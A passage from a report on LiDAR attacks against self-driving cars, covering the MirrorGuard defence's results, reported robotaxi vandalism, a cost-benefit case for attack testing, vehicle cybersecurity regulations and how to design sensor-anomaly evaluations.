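
- The line from the sensor to each phantom point crosses the mirror's surface.
- The mirror is opaque, so the sensor cannot have seen a real object behind it in that direction.
- The mirror dims the light twice, which makes the phantom darker than most surfaces at a similar distance.

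The software searches each scan for upright, flat surfaces that could be mirrors and for groups of points that appear behind them. It tracks a suspicious group, usually over at least four scans, and combines the cues before confirming that the group is a phantom. It then deletes the phantom's points before the point cloud reaches the detector. Relabelling the phantom "unknown" would not be enough, because Autoware also stops for unknown objects.

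No single cue is enough. When Bouferroum and colleagues relied only on whether points lay behind a suspected mirror, just 58% of the points they removed came from a reflection. Dropping the darkness test barely changed precision, but it reduced the share of phantom points removed from 96% to 89%.

#### Results on recordings and in simulation

An annotator labelled individual points in 224 scans from the nine real recordings. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the points belonging to phantom objects, and 98.30% of the points it removed were reflections. It kept more than 99.99% of the other 22.9 million points. On a server processor, it took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan and finished 98.9% of them within the 100 milliseconds between scans.

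The researchers tested whether this would change how a vehicle drives by running closed-loop simulations in CARLA, with Autoware in control. They simulated two mirror angles, with ten drives per angle in each condition. They also ran further drives at one of the angles with another car following the vehicle.

| Simulated condition | Drives with a needless stop | Drives in which the following car hit the vehicle |
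|---|---|---|
| Mirror attack, no defence | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Mirror attack, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Board present, reflection switched off | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| No attack, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The third row shows that the reflection caused the stops, since the board alone did not. Even brief stops were enough for a collision. At the angle used for the following-car tests, the vehicle typically stood still for less than a second. But the drives within a condition differed only in the timing of Autoware's start-up, so they are closer to repeats of one scene per angle than to 20 separate situations. Nobody has yet run the test on a real vehicle.

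#### Excluded mirrors and informed attackers

MirrorGuard covers a single flat, stationary mirror that adds a phantom object. Bouferroum and colleagues exclude mirrors that hide objects, curved or moving mirrors, and the effects of weather and lighting. The design also doesn't cover light that bounces off a second reflective surface. MirrorGuard therefore doesn't address the mirror that hid a traffic cone from Yahia and colleagues' car or the swinging mirror in *MirrorDrift*.

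MirrorGuard also works only if the mirror is large and bright enough to identify and the phantom stays in view for several scans. In simulation, it worked at speeds up to 30 km/h. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in one of five drives at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom was visible too briefly. Autoware's tracker also barely registered the phantom in those two drives.

Bouferroum and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew every detail of the defence. Such an attacker could try to make the phantom too bright for the darkness test. With brighter phantoms, the share of points removed fell to 89% on the recordings and 82% in simulation, but Autoware did not stop in any of ten closed-loop drives. For still brighter phantoms, the researchers recommend running MirrorGuard without the darkness test. That version also prevented every stop in ten drives, but it removed fewer points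 from ordinary mirror phantoms.

Another informed attacker creates a phantom beside a real road user to try to make the filter delete the real one's points. In simulation, MirrorGuard then deleted at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's, far too few to hide either. These results are encouraging, but they come from MirrorGuard's designers, who changed the brightness in software. An independent team with real mirrors might find a weakness that the designers did not consider.

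### Small error rates over millions of scans

Attacks are rare, so a defence runs almost entirely on clean data, where it can only do harm. MirrorGuard wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million returns that were not reflections (0.002%), or about two per scan. At that rate, with a sensor running at ten scans a second, it would remove over two million genuine returns in 28 hours.

The harm from MirrorGuard's removals depends on where the missing points are. Losing two points on a building is harmless, but a distant car may return only 100 points, so 483 removals concentrated on it could erase it from four scans in a row. Only one of the 483 removed points was in the vehicle's path. The removal rate was also measured in scenes with a mirror in view. In 4,844 simulated scans without an attack, MirrorGuard removed nothing.

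There is less evidence from real traffic. The researchers tested MirrorGuard on two public city recordings totalling 459 scans, or 46 seconds of driving. It removed none of the 64,006 object-height returns on the vehicle's path, but it deleted points from dark real objects elsewhere. Even if all 459 scans were independent, the 3/*N* rule would only put the rate of scans with a false removal on the path below about 0.65%.

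Developers need a much lower limit. Suppose a filter wrongly deletes a whole road user in one scan out of 100,000. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each scanning ten times a second for ten hours a day, that would happen 3,600 times a day. Tracking would bridge many of these gaps, but not if the same unusual object triggered the filter in scan after scan.

Defences that only raise an alarm have the same problem. A check that flags 10% of clean scans would raise 3,600 false alarms an hour. If an attack in that hour lasted 32 scans and the check flagged 85% of those scans, 27 alarms would be genuine, fewer than 1% of the total. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help less than if the errors were independent, because a badly fitting box tends to persist from one scan to the next.

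### Delay, new sensors and stronger attackers

Waiting for more evidence also causes delay. MirrorGuard holds back returns from the directions of suspected mirrors until it has classified them. In the closed-loop attack drives, these returns reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after their scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. At 20 km/h, a vehicle travels 4.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. At 60 km/h, it would travel 12 metres, over half the braking distance that Sato and colleagues assumed. The filter held back about 5% of each scan in the real recordings, so returns from most objects would arrive without this delay, but those from a pedestrian walking in front of a suspected mirror might be held back.

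The average processing time of 59 milliseconds does not measure this wait, so a developer has to measure the time from the scan to the release of the last point.

A defence's performance may also depend on the sensor or data its designers used. PULSAR-Net recovered 86% of points on simulated nuScenes data after training on nuScenes, but only 59% after training on KITTI. MirrorGuard needs no training and sets two thresholds during the first six seconds of a drive. It worked in simulation with 32-, 64- and 128-beam sensors, but all its real recordings come from one sensor model. Bouferroum and colleagues compared it with five models trained on simulated data. These models did well on new simulated drives, but on the real recordings, fewer than 3% of the points they removed were reflections.

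Results against an adaptive attacker hold only for the attack budget tested. CARLO withstood an informed attacker who could spoof 200 points, and ordinary fingerprinting largely stopped simple flooding until Sato's group adapted the attack to it. PULSAR-Net relies on attackers being unable to send different pulses to receivers that listen at the same moment. Its designers argue that doing so would require aiming several extremely narrow beams at a moving sensor from far away. The physical argument is good, but they have not tested the defence against an attacker who tries this.

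## How likely are such attacks, and is testing for them worth the cost?

People have burned robotaxis, trapped them with traffic cones and torn at their LiDAR sensors by hand, according to news reports up to December 2026. Those reports mention laser and mirror attacks on LiDAR only as research. A real attack could still appear in records that the news has not covered, such as the crash and recall files of the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, company reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, or the AI Incident Database. The value of testing for such attacks depends mostly on how often they happen, and there is no reliable figure for that.

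### What people do to robotaxis

People have physically interfered with self-driving cars since the early test fleets. 9to5Google's *Unhappy Arizona residents slashing Waymo tires, derailing self-driving cars, more* reports at least 21 attacks on Waymo's vehicles in Arizona from 2017 onwards. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people smashed Waymo windshields and set some of the cars on fire (Fortune, 2025).

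Some of this damage was to the LiDAR itself, in attacks that required no knowledge of scan patterns. In San Francisco, someone smashed a Cruise robotaxi's LiDAR sensors with a hand tool, according to The Drive's *Vandal Filmed Smashing Cruise Robotaxi With Hammer as Pushback Escalates* (2023). SVDaily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025) describes how prosecutors there later charged a man who allegedly put a traffic cone over one Waymo's sensor dome and damaged the top sensor of another. In July 2026, a man in Los Angeles climbed onto a Waymo and pulled pieces off its roof LiDAR, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026).

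Stopping a robotaxi takes even less effort. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that Denver police believe one man has egged Waymo's cars about 30 times since September 2026, sometimes after blocking them with his own car and traffic cones. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) puts Waymo's total cost at roughly $2,000, or about $67 per incident if that covers all 30. A person can also hold a robotaxi in place by standing close to it. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who kept one from leaving for six minutes while he punched its windows with three passengers inside. The car drove off when he stepped far enough away.

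The apparent motives are anger, protest and mischief. The Denver man's car belongs to a company that supplies Lyft drivers, so Tangermann suggests that he may resent driverless competition, but this is speculation. Some people aim lasers at vehicles for no obvious gain. In November 2026, deputies in California arrested a man on suspicion of repeatedly hitting a sheriff's helicopter with a high-powered laser, according to Victor Valley News' *50-Year-Old Man Arrested After Laser Strikes Sheriff's Helicopter In Hesperia* (2026). Someone acting on the same impulse would rarely carry out a working LiDAR attack, because it needs a laser of the right wavelength.

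### How far to trust the absence of reports

The helicopter crew located the laser quickly because they could see the beam. Lasers that interfere with LiDAR are usually infrared, which people cannot see. San Francisco's public form, *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, asks witnesses when and where an incident happened and who was involved. A witness to a laser attack could report only that a car braked for no visible reason or failed to brake. A mirror is easier to see, but few passers-by would connect it with the car's behaviour.

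The vehicle's own records may not identify the cause either. In October 2020, a Waymo minivan in Arizona braked without warning in the middle lane of a busy road, and a pickup behind it clipped its rear. The backup driver told police that the vehicle displayed a code to the effect of "stop recommended", according to Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops*. Nothing suggests an attack, but the published details don't explain the stop, and Waymo had refused to release data on how often its driving system failed. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic cut off a vehicle's point cloud from inside the sensor and caused an emergency stop that they call "indistinguishable from a benign fault".

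A developer that keeps the raw scans and camera images could learn much more. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* notes that jamming usually causes abrupt changes in point density, and a camera would show an empty road where the LiDAR detected a phantom object. Companies may therefore know of cases they haven't published, but only if they check unexplained stops for signs of interference.

The 3/*N* rule gives a rough idea of how much the silence proves. Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and add about 4 million a week. Suppose that no attack on their LiDAR has become public, and let *q* be the share of attacks that would. The upper bound on the attack rate is then

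attacks per mile ≤ 3 / (*q* × 270 million)

If every attack would become public, the bound is one attack per 90 million miles, or about 2.3 a year at the current mileage. If only one in ten would, the bound rises to 23 a year. These are upper limits on past attacks, and the true number could be zero.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

A laser attack on a moving car takes far more skill than any of the documented incidents, and someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi could use a traffic cone. Sato and colleagues had to develop their own tracking and aiming system for their road tests. The attack by Cao and colleagues hides objects below the sensor's minimum distance. The University of Florida calls the technology for it "fairly basic" but says the laser needs exact timing and careful tracking.

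In these incidents, people who wanted to obstruct or damage robotaxis chose simple methods, which supports this argument. We can only infer that they will keep doing so, and the inference is weaker for someone who wants to cause a serious crash. A cone stops a car safely and in plain view, whereas hiding an obstacle from a fast car could cause a collision that looks like the car's own mistake. Someone who wanted to cause such a crash would be much rarer than a vandal but could do much more harm.

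Other sensors may also correct the error, but most of the evidence comes from simulations and recorded data. In one physical test in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, an autonomous tactical vehicle hit an obstacle that was missing from its LiDAR data, even though its cameras were working normally.

Ordinary failures already happen often. Westword, a Denver newspaper, cites company data showing that Waymo's vehicles have been in more than 1,600 police-reported collisions since 2020. Over 270 million miles, that is about one every 170,000 miles, though other drivers may have caused many of them. SFist (2026) describes a CNN investigation that found records of hundreds of incidents, including claims that Waymo's cars had driven into roadworks, failed to yield to pedestrians or obstructed emergency services. Waymo had just suspended its freeway service in four areas while it reviewed how its vehicles handle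 construction zones. The company says its cars have far fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers, so these problems don't show that its service is unusually dangerous.

There is good evidence that common failures exist and that some of them need work. But the claim that the next dollar would prevent more harm there than in LiDAR testing is an inference, and it could be wrong. Companies already spend heavily on ordinary safety and have probably made many of the cheapest improvements, while the first test of an untested weakness may find something easy to fix.

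### The case for testing

Mirrors weaken the argument that attacks are unlikely because they require skill and expensive equipment. Yahia and colleagues used mirrors that cost about $60 in total, with no electronics. A mirror could also be left unattended and affect successive vulnerable vehicles, although no published test has shown this on a public road. The team ran its driving tests at 8 km/h, so the evidence for a cheap attack is much stronger at low speed than on a highway.

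Another argument is that vehicles in a fleet share sensors and software, so a weakness in one is likely to exist in the others. Some evidence comes from an accidental firmware error in Hesai LiDAR sensors, which disrupted several US fleets for more than 24 hours, according to OECD's *Hesai Lidar Malfunction Disrupts US Autonomous Fleets Amid National Security Concerns* (2026). Blasting News' *USA* (2026) dates the error to 2024. Neither source is strong, and the OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor.

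A roadside attack would not spread through a fleet in the same way, because a laser system follows one sensor at a time and a mirror affects only vehicles that pass it. But a method that works on one vehicle should work on others with the same sensor and software until the manufacturer changes them. As fleets grow, an attacker also has more places to find a suitable target. SFist reported in March 2026 that Waymo planned to operate in 20 cities by the end of the year.

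Testing for attacks may also reveal faults that occur without an attacker. Yahia and colleagues note that robotics researchers have long known that mirrors disrupt LiDAR mapping, and that wet roads and glossy car bodies can reflect laser light similarly. A vehicle that brakes for an attacker's mirror might also brake for a reflection in a shop window. Such reflections occur, but this report cites no published estimate of how many crashes they cause or how many of those crashes testing for attacks would prevent.

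### Threats from inside the sensor

US politicians have worried more about who makes LiDAR sensors than about attackers at the roadside. Malicious firmware could falsify or block the measurements of every vehicle that carries an affected sensor. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* points out that an attacker would need to obtain this access only once, whereas each roadside attack takes new effort.

Senator Ted Budd, who wants to restrict the Department of Transportation's use of Chinese LiDAR, argues that China could use the technology to map and shut down critical infrastructure, according to his office. CarSifu's *Chinese lidar sensors pose hacking risk to US defence equipment, says report* reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, has warned that the processors in these sensors could conceal malicious code. The foundation was describing what the hardware would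 allow, not code that anyone has found. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, considers fears about data collection "likely exaggerated" in its *Mapping a Trade Tool Kit for National and Economic Security*.

In 2026, the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory was reportedly testing Chinese-made LiDAR for cybersecurity weaknesses. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* attributes this to a TechCrunch report based on two unnamed sources, who said that one or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry were paying for the work. The laboratory told TechCrunch that it could not discuss the project. Gizmodo reports no findings, so the testing is evidence that the industry is concerned, but not that the sensors have a flaw.

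An attacker who compromised the sensors themselves could affect a whole fleet at once, but would first need access to the supplier, its updates or the maintenance of the sensors. A roadside attacker needs no such access but reaches far fewer vehicles. The two threats also need different defences, since inspecting firmware does not stop a laser or a mirror. Testing how a vehicle responds to false or missing returns helps against both, because the software that combines the sensor data and plans the route receives similar errors in either case.

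### What would make testing pay?

A simple calculation can show which of these uncertainties matters most. Let *N* be the number of attack attempts on a fleet each year and *s* the share that cause a serious crash. Let *M* be the number of serious crashes a year from accidental LiDAR errors, such as reflections. If each crash costs *L*, and testing and the resulting fixes prevent a share *r* of them at a yearly cost *C*, testing pays for itself when

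*r* × *L* × (*N* × *s* + *M*) > *C*

These numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that a serious crash costs $10 million, including injuries, legal claims and lost service, and that 5% of attempted attacks cause one. Testing and fixes cost $2 million a year and prevent half of these crashes. To break even, the programme needs to face at least eight attempted attacks a year, which would cause 0.4 serious crashes without it.

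| Attack attempts per year | Serious crashes per year from accidental errors | Yearly loss avoided | Loss avoided minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0.25 million | −$1.75 million |
| 8 | 0 | $2 million | $0 |
| 23 | 0 | $5.75 million | +$3.75 million |
| 0 | 0.4 | $2 million | $0 |

If attacks were the only concern, the programme would break even at eight attempts a year. The public record can't show whether the real number is higher or lower. If every attempt became public, the upper bound would be 2.3 a year, too low to justify the cost. If only one in ten did, the upper bound would be 23, and the programme could break even.

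The share of attempts that cause a crash affects the result just as strongly. If it were 2.5% instead of 5%, the break-even point would double to 16 attempts. A developer can estimate this share more precisely by staging attacks on a closed track, but can't test how many people will attempt an attack, so the frequency of attacks is the main unknown in the security case.

Even if LiDAR testing avoids more in losses than it costs, spending the money elsewhere might avoid more. Suppose that the same $2 million, spent on construction zones, would prevent one serious crash every two years and so avoid a loss of $5 million a year. LiDAR testing would avoid as much only if there were 20 attempted attacks a year, again leaving out accidental errors.

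Accidental errors could make testing worth the cost even if no one attacks. In the table's last row, two serious crashes in five years are enough to justify the cost. Developers can look for such errors by searching their driving logs for times when reflections, dark vehicles or other LiDARs led to hard braking or a missed object.

A small programme that replays recordings with false or missing returns is much easier to justify than one that starts with lasers on a test track. If it costs a developer $200,000 a year and prevents a quarter of the crashes instead of half, it breaks even at 1.6 attempts a year, even with no accidental crashes.

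## What do safety and security rules require developers to test?

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main binding international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It requires carmakers to assess the risk of sensor interference, but it prescribes no LiDAR test and sets no passing score. US federal guidance names LiDAR jamming and spoofing but is voluntary. Newer rules on automated driving call for a written safety argument, but several had not taken effect by December 2026.

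### Faults, limits and attacks

Carmakers divide safety into three fields, each with its own international standard. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which deals with faults such as a LiDAR receiver that stops working. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a LiDAR that gets almost no light back from a black car. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them.

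ISO 26262 doesn't cover false light in a working sensor, because the sensor has no fault. ISO 21448 covers sensors that work as designed and still report something false, but its published scope (ISO, 2022) excludes "cybersecurity threats" and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The same false reading can therefore fall under different standards depending on its cause. For example, ISO 21448 applies when a shop window reflects a parked car, but the case belongs to cybersecurity if someone puts up a mirror to create the same reflection, even if the two point clouds are identical.

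A company could overlook the attack because of this division. Its safety engineers may test ordinary reflections without considering that an attacker could choose the worst angle, while its security engineers may concentrate on networks and software. The standards allow the two teams to share a test but don't require either team to start one.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, developers identify possible attacks, rate each attack's potential harm and feasibility, and decide how to treat the risk. One method in the standard rates feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack takes. An attack using a laser that tracks a car at 60 km/h would rate as hard to carry out, because it needs experts and custom equipment. An attack using the $60 mirrors that Yahia and colleagues used would rate as much easier. A developer who analysed only the laser attack could wrongly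 conclude that all sensor-level attacks are low risk.

Other standards for automated driving contain little about attacks. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), which covers scenario-based safety evaluation on limited-access highways, does not address cybersecurity. According to its scope, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* gives guidance on demonstrating safety and only "outlines cybersecurity considerations".

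Two other voluntary standards concern how a developer argues that its vehicle is safe. UL 4600, from the US, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough to use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the safety requirements for trained models and the data used to develop them. An attack test could serve as evidence under either standard, because a claim that a detector finds pedestrians is incomplete if it holds only when nobody interferes with the detector. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety performance, so the developer would still have to choose which attack to test and justify the result.

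### The threats in UN Regulation 155

Regulation 155 requires an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each type of vehicle before an authority can approve it. The assessment must consider every threat listed in an annex and "any other relevant risk". By mid-2023, 58 parties to the underlying UN agreement were applying the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

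Two entries in the annex come close to describing a LiDAR attack. The first, "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", is easily broad enough to cover a laser. But it appears under a heading about connectivity, alongside remote keys and telematics, so a carmaker could argue that it concerns only wireless links. The second covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. Like false light, the magnet makes a working sensor give a misleading reading. But this entry concerns physical manipulation of the vehicle, which a laser operator never touches.

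The annex also covers spoofing, but its examples involve satellite positioning signals and messages between vehicles rather than light. A carmaker would still struggle to justify leaving out LiDAR attacks, because researchers have published them since 2015 and the clause on other relevant risks applies even if no entry in the annex fits.

The protections listed in the annex fit LiDAR attacks less well than the threats do:

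| Threat in the annex | Protection listed for it | Would it stop a roadside laser? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | No, because the laser needs no remote access |
| Manipulation of information collected by a sensor | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access | No, because the attacker stays outside the vehicle |
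| Falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed | Access control, plus an optional comparison of different data sources | The comparison might reveal it |

The annex lists the most useful protection, comparing data from different sources, against falsified driving data rather than sensor interference, and describes it only as something that "could" mitigate attacks. Another clause partly makes up for this by requiring the carmaker to choose an appropriate alternative, subject to the authority's approval, if a listed protection is irrelevant or insufficient.

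Carmakers, rather than LiDAR manufacturers, are responsible for compliance. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains in its guidance *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. They must identify risks from their suppliers and pass security requirements on to those suppliers. A LiDAR maker's test of timing randomization would therefore count only as part of the carmaker's evidence.

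### Approval of automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations of their kind. The two have different legal effects. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) dates the adoption of Global Technical Regulation 26 to 24 June. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* says countries have to incorporate that regulation into their own law.

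The parallel UN Regulation 185 was still a draft in December. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it cannot become law if more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It could not take effect through this procedure before the end of January 2027.

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require carmakers to show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Carmakers must submit a safety case and run a safety management system, but the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely less on "strict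 test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

This flexibility suits vehicles that differ in design and operate in different places. It also lets an assessor ask for an attack test that no rule specifies. But whether anyone asks about false or missing returns depends on the carmaker's argument and the assessor's knowledge. A UK paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provisions for assessing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group plans further amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

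Incident reporting may also miss sensor attacks. Draft guidance for the UN rules defined a reportable cyber incident as the compromise of a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the vehicle's onboard computers, which a laser does not compromise. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would broaden the definition to any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. This would make it easier to count a LiDAR attack, but a carmaker could still argue that the light affected only a sensor.

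In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Approval authorities or their technical services assess whether a system meets the specifications. EU law also requires new cars to comply with Regulation 155, so a robotaxi sold there must pass a cybersecurity assessment as well as a driving assessment.

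In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation system based on the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services under permits before then.

China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, for vehicles that can drive themselves under set conditions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative said in January 2026 that the national rules would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

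The US does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator NHTSA can require a recall if it later finds a safety defect. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is unusually explicit about LiDAR. In a clause reproduced in Upstream's *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles*, the agency says manufacturers "should consider" the risks of sensor manipulation, including "Lidar/Radar jamming and spoofing", but does not ask for a test or a measured result. Hunton's *NHTSA Publishes Final Cybersecurity Best Practices* confirms that the guidance is non-binding.

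NHTSA is also updating its separate guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs include the safety case and advanced testing methods. None has cybersecurity or sensor attacks in its title, but the testing chapter could still cover both.

California requires permits for self-driving vehicles. Under the deployment rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles introduced in 2018, a manufacturer had to certify that its vehicles met industry practice for defending against cyberattacks. This certification is binding on the company, but it doesn't show how a vehicle performs when someone attacks its LiDAR. The department has since worked on revising its rules.

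| Place | Main instrument for automated driving | Status in December 2026 | Who assesses the vehicle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Regulation 185 | Draft, open to objections | Approval authority |
| UN | Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted, but needs national law | Depends on the country |
| EU | Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Approval authority or technical service |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with full implementation planned for 2027 | Government |
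| China | GB 44721:2026 | Published, applies from July 2027 | Government |
| US, federal | NHTSA guidance | Voluntary | The manufacturer itself |
| California | State permits | Binding | Department of Motor Vehicles, partly from the manufacturer's certificates |

### Interference tests for sensors

Standards for LiDAR sensors, such as Germany's DIN SAE SPEC 91471, give manufacturers and buyers common ways to measure performance. They are voluntary and test the sensor, not the vehicle's response. An interference test at this level could place a second LiDAR nearby, as happens in traffic. This would be a useful test of crosstalk, but the interference would be milder than in a deliberate attack.

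In a crosstalk test, the second LiDAR's beam only sweeps past the sensor, so most of its pulses never replace an echo. An attacker who floods the receiver keeps the laser on it, so a sensor could pass the test and still fail to detect a pedestrian during an attack.

The legally required test for radio interference has the same problem. UN Regulation 10 requires vehicles to withstand electromagnetic fields of a stated strength, which manufacturers can measure and an authority can check. Yet all five commercial LiDARs in the *PhantomLiDAR* experiments lost points from their scans under electromagnetic interference. A standard test applies fixed conditions, but an attacker can search for the frequency and position that disturb a particular sensor most.

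### A hidden pedestrian under the rules

To sell a self-driving car in the EU, a carmaker that knows a roadside laser can hide a pedestrian from the car's LiDAR must list this attack under Regulation 155, either as interference with sensors or as another relevant risk. ISO 26262 does not require this because nothing in the car is broken, and ISO 21448 excludes the attack because it is deliberate.

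Regulation 155 requires "appropriate and sufficient testing to verify the effectiveness of the security measures implemented", so whether a company must test a LiDAR attack depends on whether it adds protection against it. If the company rates the risk as high and adds software that compares the LiDAR with the cameras, it has to show that the software works. The regulation doesn't specify whether to test with a real laser or edited recordings, or how often the attack may still hide a pedestrian from the system.

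If the company rates the attack as too difficult to be a serious risk, it may add no protection and so have nothing to test. The authority can reject that reasoning, and it must refuse approval if protections are not proportionate to the risks. But the authority tests only a sample of the protections, focusing on the risks rated as high, so a low rating also makes an independent check less likely.

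The approval authority sees the risk assessment, the tests and their outcome, and keeps trade secrets confidential. Within 14 days of approving the vehicle, it uploads the approval and supporting documents to a secure database for authorities in other countries. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the results, so outside researchers may never learn whether the company tested the vehicle against a laser attack.

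| Document | Must the company list the attack? | Must it test? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (voluntary) | No | No | No result required |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (voluntary) | Yes, if its analysis identifies the attack | Protections it adopts | The company and any customer or assessor it shows |
| UN Regulation 155 (binding where applied) | Yes, on a reasonable reading | Protections it adopts | Approval authorities |
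| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | If its safety case needs to address it | No fixed attack test | Approval authority |
| NHTSA guidance (voluntary) | It "should consider" the risk | No | No result required |

The manufacturer's duties under Regulation 155 continue after the sale. It has to monitor vehicles for attacks, keep data that investigators can use to analyse those attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year. If a laser attack caused a crash, these records might be the first official evidence of such an attack, provided the manufacturer had kept the raw scans.

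## What should an evaluation of sensor anomalies contain?

A sound evaluation compares the same drive with and without a specified sensor anomaly and measures how much the anomaly changes the vehicle's behavior. No safety rule prescribes such a test for LiDAR, so evaluators have to design their own. None of the studies described here includes every step below, but several do some of them well.

### The attacker's position and knowledge

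Evaluators should write down where the attacker stands and what the attacker knows before they choose any data. "A roadside attacker" is too vague because flooding removes the most points in the middle of the attacked sector, so someone directly behind a pedestrian can hide that pedestrian more easily than someone across the road can.

The evaluation should specify separately what the attacker knows about the detector, the sensor and the site. It should also specify whether the attacker can see the detector's output, which someone at the roadside normally cannot.

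There are too many possible attacks to test them all. The error graphs by Zhang, Luo and colleagues can help pick the ones that could plausibly end in a crash. Two experts draw each graph independently and settle their differences. Fifteen specialists reviewed the method, and 73% thought an expert could draw the graph for a familiar paper in under an hour. Only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

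### An attack budget based on measurements

A test with no limits on the attacker reveals very little, because any detector will miss a car if a simulation deletes all the returns around it. Each limit should come from a measurement on real hardware, and the evaluation should report the sensor, distance and speed used in that measurement.

These conditions can change a limit severalfold. Zhang, Panse and colleagues cite an attack alongside the target that produced 4,200 false points, about four times the highest average that Sato and colleagues achieved against a car approaching at 60 km/h.

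If nobody has measured an attack on the sensor under test, the evaluator can use a limit measured on a similar sensor but should say so. Repeating the test at half and at double the measured limit also helps. A detector that withstands 1,000 false points but accepts nearly every phantom at 1,200 has little margin if attackers improve their equipment.

### A clean twin for every attack

An evaluation needs a clean version of every altered sequence, which is the same recording or simulated drive without the anomaly. The road, the traffic and the detector are then identical, so evaluators can attribute a difference in the output to the anomaly. LiDAR-SHIELD, the testing framework by Gkillas and colleagues, obtains the detector's output for each clean sample before starting an attack. If the detector uses earlier scans, both versions should start from the same scan so that the detector has the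 same memory when the attack begins.

The software that adds the anomaly can also cause errors. A simulation that sorts returns into a grid of directions, for example, might shift or lose some of them even if it adds no phantom. Evaluators can check for this by running a third copy through the same software with the attack turned off. Bouferroum and colleagues did something similar when they left the mirror board at the simulated roadside and switched off only its reflection. On a test track, evaluators can leave the laser equipment in its usual place and block the beam.

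### Errors that nobody intended

The same evaluation should cover reflections in windows, halos around road signs, very dark cars, dirt on the sensor and interference from other LiDARs. A vehicle should not brake for a reflected car, whether the reflection comes from a shop window or an attacker's mirror, so evaluators can score both the same way.

An evaluation that includes interference from other LiDARs also tests timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting, which both reduce that interference. Other everyday conditions remain largely untested. Bouferroum and colleagues tested their defence on public recordings of drives past shopfronts, but they say that glass façades and wet roads still need a dedicated test.

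The evaluation should also include late data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite attacks that delayed perception by more than eight seconds in some cases, and an overloaded computer could cause a shorter delay without an attacker. If scans arrive one second late at 60 km/h, the vehicle is about 17 metres past the point where the sensor recorded them.

Evaluators should report accidental errors separately from attacks. The average rate per kilometre driven is a sensible measure of the risk from reflections, because nobody chooses where they occur.

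### From the detector to a closed track

Testing the detector first is easy, since a computer can process thousands of altered sequences. But the results can overstate the danger, because cameras or tracking may correct the detector's errors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sustaining a prediction error over six scans was much harder than causing it in one.

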